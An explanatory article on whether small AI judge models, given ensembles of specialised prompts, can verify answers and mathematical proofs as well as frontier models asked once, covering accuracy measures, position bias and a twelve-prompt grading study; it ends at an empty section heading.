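# Can a smaller AI verifier, asked the right way, judge better than a larger model asked once?

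## What does a verifier do, and what would count as a smaller one winning?

A verifier, or judge, is an AI model that decides whether another model's output is correct. The other model is the generator, and its output may be an answer to a question, a mathematical proof, a piece of code or a record of what an AI agent did. Language models have served as judges since at least 2023, when Zheng and colleagues showed that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers generally agreed well with human preferences. Developers now use judges to rank models, choose among several attempts at the same task and supply the reward signal in training.

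A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models usually solve more problems and cost more per call. Developers often use a strong model as the judge, but a small one may be cheap enough to ask a dozen times, in a dozen different ways, for roughly the price of asking a large one once or twice. Whether those dozen verdicts are better than the large model's verdict depends on the task and on what "better" means.

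### A proof that reads well

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of how hard it can be to judge a proof. In a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each entry in row n of Pascal's triangle is raised to the power k and the results are added. The task is to find every k for which the total is a multiple of n + 1 for all n. The correct answer is every even k. The generator, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, gave that answer with a tidy proof in numbered steps.

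Its argument against odd k is sound. For even k, it counts tables of zeros and ones with n rows and k columns, in which every column holds the same number of ones. The number of such tables equals the total in the problem. Next it writes the n rows around a polygon with n + 1 corners and puts a star on the remaining corner. Turning the polygon moves the star, so the starred polygons fall into groups of n + 1, and their number is a multiple of n + 1. The argument is correct up to this point, but it then wrongly claims that polygons and tables match one to one, which would finish the proof. Reading the rows clockwise from the star gives the same table wherever the star sits, so each table belongs to n + 1 different polygons, and the number of polygons is a multiple of n + 1 whether or not the number of tables is. In the smallest case, with n = 1 and k = 2, there are two tables and four polygons.

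Mahdavi and colleagues gave the proof to GPT-5, a stronger model than the generator, with its reasoning effort set high, and GPT-5 accepted it. In its summary, GPT-5 approved the step that fails, writing "The bijection and counting are clear" (a bijection is a one-to-one matching). It also wrote that the conclusion "matches the ground truth", so it probably had a known correct answer to compare against.

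The simplest way to use a judge is to ask for a one-shot verdict, which is a single answer to a single general prompt, without repetition, splitting of the question or outside help such as a known correct answer. The procedure is everything about the judging except the model, including the wording of the prompts, the number of calls and the rule that combines the verdicts. A more elaborate procedure might ask the same question five times, show the judge a second model's objections, or supply the known answer. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt instructing the judge to look for simple counterexamples to every stated lemma or claim, such as small integers.

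### Why a small judge might be enough

The hope that small models can judge well comes from the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes many trials but checking a full grid is trivial. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, add the example of factoring large numbers, where it is hard to find the primes but easy to multiply them back together. Naik and colleagues conjecture from this asymmetry that solving Olympiad problems may take a frontier model, one of the most capable available, while checking the solutions may not. The benchmark paper *Hard2Verify* (2025) suggests something similar about verifiers for difficult mathematics.

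Wei lists exceptions to this asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue in *The Future of Facts* that the phrase "generation-verification gap" covers at least three different phenomena. A model may recognise a fact it cannot recall, confirm the result of a computation it could not have carried out, or prefer prose it could not have written. Evidence that small models are good at one of these is weak evidence about the others.

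A proof in ordinary prose is an awkward case because, unlike a Sudoku, it doesn't come with a complete list of things to check. The decisive test for the polygon argument takes seconds, but the judge has to think of it, which probably requires some of the same insight as solving the problem. If so, a small model could fail either because it can't follow the mathematics or because it can but doesn't look in the right place. A better procedure could easily fix only the second kind of failure.

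### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can pass a wrong answer, as GPT-5 did, or fail a correct one. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) uses the clearest names for these errors, false acceptance and false rejection. Most papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but which error each term refers to varies between papers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) defines a false positive as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and Zhou and colleagues likewise treat acceptance as the positive verdict. Naik and colleagues treat finding an error as the positive event, so a flawed proof that the verifier accepts is a false negative in their paper but would be a false positive in the other two.

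Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading when correct and wrong answers are not equally common. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct. A judge that accepts every answer without reading it scores 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. This judge accepts 100% of the correct answers and rejects 0% of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than flipping a coin. A judge that is right on 80% of each kind accepts 560 of the 700 correct answers and rejects 240 of the 300 wrong ones. It is right 800 times in total and scores 80% on both measures.

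Now suppose the problems get harder and only 100 of the 1,000 answers are correct.

| Judge | Accuracy, 700 correct | Accuracy, 100 correct | Balanced accuracy, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| Right on 80% of each kind | 80% | 80% | 80% |

On the harder set, a judge that rejects everything has higher plain accuracy than one that can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder case from practice, in which two judges look for safety violations in a set where 8.3% of the responses contain one. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because harmless responses are so common. Balanced accuracy is higher for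 the first judge, which catches more violations, at 81% to 75%. It is also the same whichever verdict is called positive, so the confusion over names does not affect it.

Davidson and colleagues make a related correction. They take the judge's accuracy and subtract what it would score by always giving the more common verdict. The 80% judge then scores 10 points on the first set and below zero on the second.

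Balanced accuracy doesn't show what share of accepted answers are wrong, though, and that share depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers being judged. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for estimating how often models misbehave, where both kinds of error distort the estimate. Someone who wants to keep wrong proofs out of a library cares more about false acceptances. From the first set, the 80% judge accepts 560 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so about one accepted answer in ten is wrong. From the harder set, it accepts 80 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong, even though its balanced accuracy is the same.

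### Asking the same judge again

Self-consistency is a separate matter: how often a judge gives the same verdict when someone asks it the same thing again. Naik and colleagues put each proof to the judge three times with the same prompt and count the proofs on which all three verdicts agree. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asks fifty times and reports a flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. These scales are not interchangeable. A judge that returns its usual verdict nine times in ten has a flip rate of 10%, yet three verdicts in a row will agree only 73% of the time. (Confusingly, "self-consistency" is also the name of a way of producing answers, in which a generator tries a problem many times and keeps the commonest result.)

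Neither number shows whether the verdicts are right. The judge that accepts everything is perfectly self-consistent. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which the more consistent of two small models agreed less with human ratings. Repetition reveals random errors, which vary from one call to the next, but it can't distinguish a systematic error, which the judge makes every time, from a well-founded verdict.

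### Accepting an answer and choosing among several

In the cases above, the judge evaluates one answer at a time. Often it must instead pick the best of several attempts at the same task. Mahdavi and colleagues call this selection and treat it as a separate problem from deciding whether a single proof is correct.

A natural measure for selection is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the judge scores a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it on records of AI agents carrying out tasks in a computer terminal. It is closely related to AUROC, a standard measure for classifiers, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines as the chance that a random correct item outscores a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. However, AUROC often pools answers from all tasks. Pooling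 can overstate the ability of a judge that merely gives higher scores on easy tasks, where most answers are correct. Iyengar corrects for this by modelling each task separately.

A judge can be excellent at selecting the best answer and useless at deciding which answers to accept. For example, a judge might score answers from 1 to 20, accept anything above 10, and give every correct answer 19 and every wrong answer 18. Its pairwise accuracy would be 100%, but it would accept every answer, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%. Raising the threshold to 18.5 would fix this completely, but finding that threshold requires answers already marked right or wrong.

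A judge can also be a decent gatekeeper but a poor selector if it rarely errs but gives its highest scores to the few wrong answers it accepts. Iyengar shows that when a system submits one of the accepted answers at random, its success depends on how many of the accepted answers are correct on average. When the system draws many candidates and submits the top-scoring one, its success depends on how reliable the judge's highest scores are. If every candidate is wrong, as often happens on the hardest problems, a judge that can only choose will pick a wrong answer, while one that can reject might return nothing.

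### Three claims about small judges

"A small judge can beat a large one" can mean any of the following:

- (a) A small model with a good procedure beats a large model that gives a one-shot verdict.
- (b) A small model beats a large model when both use that procedure.
- (c) A small model beats a large model when both have the same budget.

Naik and colleagues test the claim in (a). Their small open-weight models judge each proof in twelve calls, using a mixture of general and specialised prompts, while the frontier models get one call per verdict. This is the right comparison for someone choosing between those two set-ups. But it changes both the model and the procedure, so a win for the small model may come entirely from the procedure, and the large model might gain just as much from it. Testing whether size still matters requires giving both models the same procedure and the same tuning.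 If researchers refine the prompts on labelled examples with only one model as the judge, the comparison is no longer equal.

There is more than one way to measure whether two judges use equal resources. Iyengar multiplies the number of parameters, raised to some power, by the number of tokens (fragments of words) that the model writes. A power of 1 gives the computing work. A power of about 0.7 approximates what providers charge, since their prices rise more slowly than model size. Suppose a judge is one-tenth the size of its rival and writes replies of the same length. Twelve calls to it take as much computing work as 1.2 calls to the large model, but they cost as much as about 2.4 calls at the approximated prices. So a small judge could comfortably beat a single call to the large model even though, at those prices, its twelve calls cost more than two large-model calls. Developers of closed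 frontier models mostly do not publish parameter counts, so price is the only practical measure for many comparisons. Waiting time has to be measured separately, because the twelve calls can run in parallel and a small model usually answers faster.

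## How far behind are smaller judges when every model is asked once?

The gap that a better procedure would have to close ranges from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points, depending on the task. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, measured it in autumn 2026 on several established benchmarks. Two of the judges were Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters that runs on a laptop, and GPT-5.6, a far more capable OpenAI model. Both had to give a verdict straight away, without reasoning first. (Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, so strictly speaking it got two calls.)

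| Benchmark | The judge has to pick | Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-5.6 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | the chatbot answer that people preferred | 81.5% | 83.1% | 1.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | the best of four answers | 72.3% | 82.7% | 10.4 |
| RM-Bench | the better answer, whatever its style | 76.2% | 88.4% | 12.2 |
| JudgeBench | the correct answer to a hard question | 65.6% | 84.4% | 18.8 |
| LLMBar | the answer that follows the instruction | 67.3% | 87.8% | 20.5 |

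Guessing scores 25% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on the others. The two models score nearly the same on MT-Bench, where the labels show which answer human raters preferred. Raters often disagree, which probably limits every judge's score. JudgeBench is more relevant here because it pairs a correct and a wrong answer to the same question in mathematics, coding, logic or an academic subject. The small model gets about a third of these pairs wrong.

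Letting a judge reason before its verdict still counts as asking it once, and it narrows the gap a great deal. With up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93.1%, so the gap fell from 19 points to 9. On LLMBar it fell from about 20 points to 5. With reasoning, the small model's median verdict took 117 seconds on a laptop. Many published comparisons let only one judge reason, and these figures suggest that this difference can matter as much as the choice of model.

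Size is also a poor guide when the models come from different years. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the developers wanted to replace Qwen3-235B, a judge that ran on four server nodes, with one that needed less hardware. The newer Qwen3.6-27B fits on one node and scored higher on JudgeBench, 84.0% to 77.5%. The difference in size is less lopsided than it looks, because the older model uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for any one token. Still, some models considered small in late 2026 judge better than much larger ones from a year or so earlier.

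### Hard problems and strong generators

Zhou and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment on why the gap varies. They used 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both a generator and a verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 college-level exam questions and 901 that mostly test reasoning about short texts. Every generator tried every problem 64 times, and the verifiers judged eight of those attempts, four correct and four wrong where the generator had produced enough of each. For each attempt, a verifier received the problem and the attempt but no reference answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave one verdict.

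Verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct answers on harder problems, meaning those the generators solved less often. Their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

One of the paper's examples suggests why. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up the same. After Alice's move, two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour she moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small generator, got this right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer because it didn't match. A verifier that checks answers by solving the problem itself can reject correct ones when its own solution is wrong, which is often the case on hard problems.

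This habit can even push a judge below chance. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer because none matches its own. If the generator's wrong answers are split equally between the two wrong options, the judge also accepts half of them because they match its own. It therefore judges 0% of correct answers and 50% of wrong answers correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on hard text-reasoning problems and explain it this way.

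By contrast, the generator's strength barely changed how often verifiers accepted correct answers, but greatly changed how often they caught wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Harder problems don't explain the drop, because the comparison uses only problems that every generator got wrong at least once.

In a second example, two people each pick one of the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. Only 2 is even, so the sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, which covers 26 of the 36 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added up all of them, including the odd sums, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction and gave the right answer itself. GPT-4o made a less obvious mistake. It forgot that both people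 could pick 2, and the rest of its solution followed logically from that omission. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, although it had just solved the same problem correctly when judging the weaker model. The verifier was able to solve the problem, but a fluent argument kept it from using that ability. A better procedure might plausibly fix that kind of failure.

The third variable was the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On average, better solvers were better verifiers, but the relationship depended on the difficulty of the problems. On medium problems, verification improved roughly linearly with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, however good the verifier was at solving. On easy problems, verifiers that solved nearly everything still differed widely in how well they judged.

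Zhou and colleagues then compared a weak verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o. To measure how much each one helped as a filter, they took the share of correct answers among those it accepted and subtracted the share among all the generator's answers. The two verifiers scored close to each other on easy problems, on the hardest problems, and when the generator was strong. On text-reasoning problems with the strongest generator, the 7B model rejected more wrong answers than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct ones.

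These ties are not very encouraging for small judges, because they occur where neither verifier helps much. Filtering raised the share of correct answers by at most 10 points on the easiest and hardest problems, and also by at most 10 points on answers from Qwen2.5-72B, the strong generator. GPT-4o was clearly better on medium problems with weak or middling generators, where filtering helped most.

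All of these models are old, and most gave short explanations instead of reasoning at length. Two Qwen3 reasoning models showed mostly the same patterns, except that they also got better at catching errors as problems got easier. The general relationships may well hold for current models, but the boundaries between difficulty levels have surely moved. A problem that was hard for these generators may be of medium difficulty for a small model today.

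### One criterion at a time

The gap is much smaller when someone has already decided what the judge should look for. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote demanding tasks and 15 to 60 grading criteria for each. They then marked whether reports by three AI models met each criterion. A judge sees the report and one criterion, but not the task, and the non-reasoning judges answer with a single token, yes or no.

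GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 score of 76.3, GPT-4.1-mini scored 76.4, and GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in the family, scored 67.9. An F1 score for "yes" combines the share of the judge's yeses that are right with the share of true yeses it finds. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "no", so it serves much the same purpose as balanced accuracy. GPT-4.1 cost five times as much to run as mini. The researchers had chosen the prompt by testing templates on GPT-4.1, which if anything should have favoured the larger model.

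The judges probably tie because the expert who wrote the criteria has already worked out what a good answer should contain. For example, one criterion for a finance report is that it should mention how breaking a vaccine fund's liquidity policy could hurt the fund's credit rating. A judge only has to find that statement in the report, not determine whether it is important or true. Wang and colleagues compare this to textual entailment, an old language-processing task in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another. The flawed Olympiad proof about polygons would probably also be easier to judge with a criterion such as "shows that each table corresponds to exactly one polygon", because the criterion identifies the step to check.

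Below a certain size, though, models judge even narrow criteria poorly. In the Llama 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 45.7, the 8-billion model 73.2, the 70-billion model 75.4 and the 405-billion model 77.0, so most of the improvement came between the two smallest models. GPT-4.1-nano's errors also varied with which model had written the report. The share of criteria it marked as met was 14.5 points below the experts' for reports by OpenAI's o3, but only 0.7 points below for reports by xAI's Grok 4. Using it to rank the two would have put o3 far too low. ProfBench subtracts this unevenness from the main score, which leaves GPT-4.1 at 75.4, GPT-4.1-mini at 74.9 and GPT-4.1-nano at 54.1.

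Small judges have caught up even though the task isn't solved. The best judge of any size reached 79.2, while the experts agreed with each other almost perfectly when they re-marked a sample. Larger models seem to hit a limit that extra size alone doesn't remove.

### The same models on hard reasoning

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, tested the same three GPT-4.1 models on a much harder task. Their benchmark has 1,483 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, to problems in mathematics, logic, specialist subjects and everyday reasoning. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and the researchers matched the two answers in each pair closely in length so that a judge could not choose by length. The judge writes an explanation, then picks an answer. It sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and scores only if it picks the correct answer both times. A judge that guesses will score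 about 25% and pick the same answer both times on half the pairs.

| Judge | Narrow criteria (macro-F1) | Hard pairs, right in both orders | Hard pairs, same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 59.7% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.4 | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 67.9 | 30.5% | 50.5% |

How far behind a smaller judge is depends heavily on which smaller model is used. Mini stays within about 3 points of the full model, while nano is a mediocre judge of narrow criteria and does little better than guessing on hard pairs. The first column comes from Wang and colleagues and the other two from Xu and colleagues. The scales differ, so the columns can't be subtracted from one another.

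The gap reopens with a much stronger judge. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 73.1%, against 59.7% for GPT-4.1 and 30.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding about strong generators. A strong model's errors reduce weak and middling judges to similar accuracy, and the gap reappears only when the larger judge is good enough to catch those errors. Training can also substitute for size. A 7-billion-parameter judge that Xu and colleagues trained specifically to compare reasoning scored 45.0%, about the same as GPT-4o's 45.3%.

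### Swapping the order of the answers

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets. The largest judge did better than the smallest on two of them.

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% |
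| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| PandaLM (human preferences) | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers, three grades) | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The fall on Judge's Verdict may be noise, since that set has only 200 examples. The PandaLM result is more surprising, because a 19-fold increase in size made no difference even though other models scored well above 77%. Most of the gain on LLMBar came from the first step, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which took accuracy to 61.7%. After a correction for the number of tests, only this step was statistically significant, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. These tests don't show that the 4B model is as good as the 32B one, since Yang and colleagues compared only neighbouring sizes, and two modest gains can add up to a real difference.

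They also checked how often a judge changes its choice when the two answers swap places. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B did so on 32% of pairs, while larger commercial models from the Chinese company MiniMax did so on 12% to 15%. On JudgeBench, Subramanian found rates of 39% for Kev-4B, a small model built for quick verdicts, and 8% to 13% for the strongest models of that type. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B choose whichever answer comes second about 80% of the time.

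A judge that flips on a pair is wrong in exactly one of the two orders, so Qwen3-1.7B's flips on 32% of pairs account for 16 points of its lost accuracy. But the model was wrong on nearly 54% of pairs. If its accuracy is similar in both orders, the other 38 points or so come from pairs on which it made the same wrong choice twice, and showing it both orders doesn't expose those mistakes. LLMBar deliberately includes bad answers that look good, and the small model seems to choose them consistently.

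Weak judges are also sensitive to which model generated the answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), the weakest judge's accuracy differed by 5 to 8 points between two generators, while the strongest judge's differed by less than 1 point.

### Known answers and long texts

Most of the large gaps above arise when the judge has no reference answer. With one, the judge only has to check whether two answers agree, not solve the problem itself. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short reference answer for each JudgeBench question and gave it to 14 models that, like Kev-4B, return a verdict without writing any text. Kev-4B rose from 66.6% to 88.0%, and eleven of the others reached between 90% and 93%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best frontier judge's 94.7%. These results depend on a larger model having solved the problems first.

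*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models as judges of 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, with the verified solutions provided. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, which leaves little room for smaller judges to fall behind. That average is somewhat inflated, because the researchers took the correct label for most answers from near-unanimous agreement among the judges themselves. The share of a judge's errors that were false acceptances varied by up to 56 percentage points between models, so two judges with the same accuracy could accept very different numbers of wrong answers.

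The gap is wider on long inputs. Five of Subramanian's quick-verdict models were statistically level with GPT-5.6 run without reasoning on ordinary comparisons, but on long inputs even the strongest trailed it by 10 to 12 points. Mathematical proofs are often long, and, as the polygon proof showed, knowing the final answer helps less in judging a proof than in judging an answer to an exam question. Naik and colleagues put the gap between small open models and frontier models on proofs at roughly ten points.

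## Can a set of specialised prompts bring a small model up to a frontier verdict?

A set of eight prompts closed most of the gap in judging competition proofs between a 35-billion-parameter model and a frontier model asked once. Naik and colleagues published this test, the most direct so far, in April 2026. They used four open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, and two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judges.

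The proofs came from three datasets of language models' attempts at competition problems, all graded by human experts. One, IMO-GradingBench, has 1,000 attempts at problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Another, ProofBench, covers several recent competitions. Graders on IMO-GradingBench gave each proof 0 to 7 points, and Naik and colleagues counted only a 7 as correct. The judges saw the problem and the proof, but no reference solution or marking scheme.

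Each judge first received one general prompt that asked for a detailed analysis and then a verdict. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models were also less self-consistent than the frontier models, by up to about 25 points.

### Copying an error and mending it

Naik and colleagues describe two ways a small judge misses an error. It may copy the flawed step into its own analysis and continue as if it had checked the step, or it may correct the step without flagging the error and then approve the corrected version.

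Suppose a proof shows that 6a and 6b leave the same remainder when divided by 9, and concludes that a and b do too. That is false: 6 × 1 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24 both leave remainder 6, but 1 and 4 leave different remainders. It follows only that a and b leave the same remainder when divided by 3. A judge that copies the error will write "dividing by 6, a and b leave the same remainder mod 9" and continue. One that repairs it will write the correct statement about division by 3, notice that the rest of the proof still works, and wrongly accept the proof even though it contains a false claim as written.

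GPT-5's comment that the bijection in the polygon proof was "clear" looks like copying. More mathematical ability might not have helped there, since the judge apparently never tested that step.

One of the study's prompts, Proof Repair, uses the second habit. For each step, the judge works out what would have to change if that step were wrong. If it can name a specific change that the proof needs, it must reject the proof. A judge that would otherwise have silently fixed the step about remainders must now report the fix and reject the proof.

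### Searching for prompts automatically

Writing such prompts by hand is slow, but a program can do much of it. It usually starts with answers that people have already marked right or wrong. The judge grades these answers using a prompt, and the program counts its mistakes. A language model then uses the mistakes to propose new wordings, and the best of these go into the next round. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists this approach alongside two others, one that searches for prompts with reinforcement learning and one that uses an evolutionary algorithm.

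In practice the approaches overlap. Kleinkop et al. (2026), in *PromptOps*, describe EvoPrompt, which runs an evolutionary search with a language model supplying the mutations, and GEPA, which adds written reflection on what went wrong. GEPA also keeps a prompt unless another prompt beats it on every example, so a prompt that catches one rare kind of error can be kept even if its average score is mediocre. HPSS, designed specifically for judges, separately varies the criteria, the scoring scale and the order of the prompt's parts. Kleinkop et al. point out that most evaluations of these methods tune a prompt once against one fixed set of examples. A prompt that does well on that set may have overfitted to it.

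Naik and colleagues used a search guided by a language model to find twelve prompts for detecting errors, including the general one. With one, the judge quotes a few sentences of the proof and analyses them before moving on to the next few. Another lists common non-sequiturs, including the faulty division in the example above. The harshest, Extreme Skeptic, makes rejection the default and requires it if the judge has any doubt about any step.

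Together, these prompts let GPT-OSS-120B find all but 3 of 140 annotated errors. Naik and colleagues conclude that small models mostly have the mathematical ability they need, but that a general prompt fails to elicit it. Mahdavi and colleagues similarly found that when they sampled several judgements of the same proof, the model often caught the mistake in at least one. It is therefore plausible that small models have this unused ability, at least for competition problems. But a dozen differently aimed attempts at each error make this a generous test, and a working judge must also avoid rejecting correct proofs.

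When Naik and colleagues ran each prompt by itself on IMO-GradingBench, the Extreme Skeptic prompt let few flawed proofs through but rejected many correct ones. The prompt for finding counterexamples to stated lemmas rejected very few correct proofs but missed many errors. The general prompt accepted more flawed proofs than any other. A system that rejected a proof whenever any of the twelve prompts produced an objection would catch nearly every error, but it would also reject many correct proofs.

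### The final ensemble

Naik and colleagues' final prompts are milder. They leave out Proof Repair and the lemma prompt, and the new sceptical prompt treats a proof as correct if "a reasonable mathematician would accept it". The judge makes twelve calls per proof.

| Prompt | Calls | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General grading | 5 | Estimate a score from 0 to 7 and accept only a 7 |
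| Per-step grading | 1 | Look for the first step that is wrong or unjustified |
| Skeptical grading | 1 | Try hard to find a real flaw, ignoring small gaps |
| Entailment analysis | 1 | Compare what the proof shows with what the problem asks |
| Per-claim analysis | 1 | List the claims and decide whether any doubtful one is fatal |
| Theorem usage | 1 | Check that each theorem's conditions hold where the proof uses it |
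| Topic-specific, first version | 1 | Be lenient on geometry and strict on number theory and combinatorics |
| Topic-specific, second version | 1 | Check that the proof covers every case and that its steps are valid |

A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls approve it, so it takes five objections to reject one. The five general calls can reject a proof on their own, but no single specialised prompt can, so an error that only one or two specialised prompts expose gets through. The rule gives up some of the search stage's near-perfect error detection in exchange for fewer false rejections.

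On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B rose from 75.5% to 85.2% balanced accuracy, and its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. These gains, of 9.7 and 15.2 points, differ from the largest gains given in the paper's abstract, 9.1 and 15.9 points. The abstract most likely averages over the three datasets, as several of the paper's charts do. If the 76.6% baseline is also an average, Qwen3.5-35B ends up at 85.7%, 2 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is close enough for the paper's description, "on par", to be reasonable.

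Verifiers with similar balanced accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble wrongly accepted 14% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejected 14% of correct ones. Gemini 3.1, at its low reasoning setting, also accepted 14% of flawed proofs. GPT-5.2 at high effort rejected more correct proofs than the ensemble did but accepted only 5% of flawed ones, so someone who wants to keep flawed proofs out of a library would still choose GPT-5.2. (The paper's description of 14% as "well below" GPT-5.2's 5% must be a slip.)

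### Is it the variety or the number of calls?

Asking twelve times might work better than asking once, regardless of what the prompts contain. To test this, Naik and colleagues tried two alternatives on Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. In one, they merged all the prompts into a single long prompt and asked once. This did about as well as the original general prompt, so a longer checklist alone was not enough to improve the verdicts.

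In the other comparison, they repeated the best single prompt twelve times and counted votes. They chose the threshold for acceptance after seeing the results, which gave this version an unfair advantage, but it still had lower balanced accuracy and lower self-consistency than the varied set. This is the study's best evidence that the content of the prompts matters. Their explanation is that answers to the same prompt tend to be wrong on the same proofs, whereas errors are less correlated when the prompts target different weaknesses.

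They also tried letting the small models think for longer, on a sample of 400 proofs. High reasoning effort improved both measures, and adding the ensemble improved them further. The ensemble's twelve ordinary calls usually beat one high-effort call, but with GPT-OSS-120B, a single high-effort call gave better balanced accuracy than the ensemble. Anyone using that model who cares only about accuracy could use high reasoning effort without the specialised prompts.

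None of these comparisons tests GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with the ensemble, so they don't show how far the frontier models would outperform the small model if they used it too.

### What went into the prompts

Stronger models helped with the writing and labelling behind the prompts, so some frontier-level work was done once, at the design stage, and the small model then reused it on every proof. This is a sensible way to save money, but the result is weaker evidence that small models could oversee strong ones without help from a stronger model.

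The tuning also used part of one of the three datasets. Naik and colleagues report gains on all three, and across different judge models, which makes simple memorisation unlikely. But the datasets are similar, since all three consist of graded attempts at competition problems. Some of the wording from the search stage also looks fitted to particular proofs. For instance, the lemma prompt warns the judge about removing an edge from a star-shaped graph. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, avoided this overlap by designing its judge's prompt with 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs, all for tasks outside the benchmark.

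Patterns peculiar to a dataset could easily have shaped the topic-specific prompt, which is lenient towards geometry. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a rule that relies on such patterns and ignores the mathematics, using the Open Proof Corpus, another collection of graded proofs. The rule rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle", accepts the remaining ones if they contain three hyphens in a row, and rejects everything else. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often got geometry wrong in that collection, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which were right more often than others, tended to separate sections with hyphens. A prompt search guided only by whether verdicts are right or wrong can't distinguish such a shortcut from a real improvement in checking.

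Part of the gain may also come from telling the judge what the graders wanted. The general grading prompt in the ensemble describes the 7-point scale and tells the judge to accept only proofs that earn full marks, while the original prompt doesn't mention a scale. This can't explain all of the gain, because the ensemble still helped when Naik and colleagues counted 6-point proofs as correct.

The choice of prompt matters for large models too. One prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst judges at the start. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that weaker models are generally more sensitive to wording than stronger ones, and it recommends testing prompts thoroughly before using a weak judge. GPT-5.2's loss suggests doing the same for strong ones. Any "frontier verdict" also depends on the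 prompt used to get it, and a poor prompt for the large model could make a small model look like the better judge.

### When the labels are wrong

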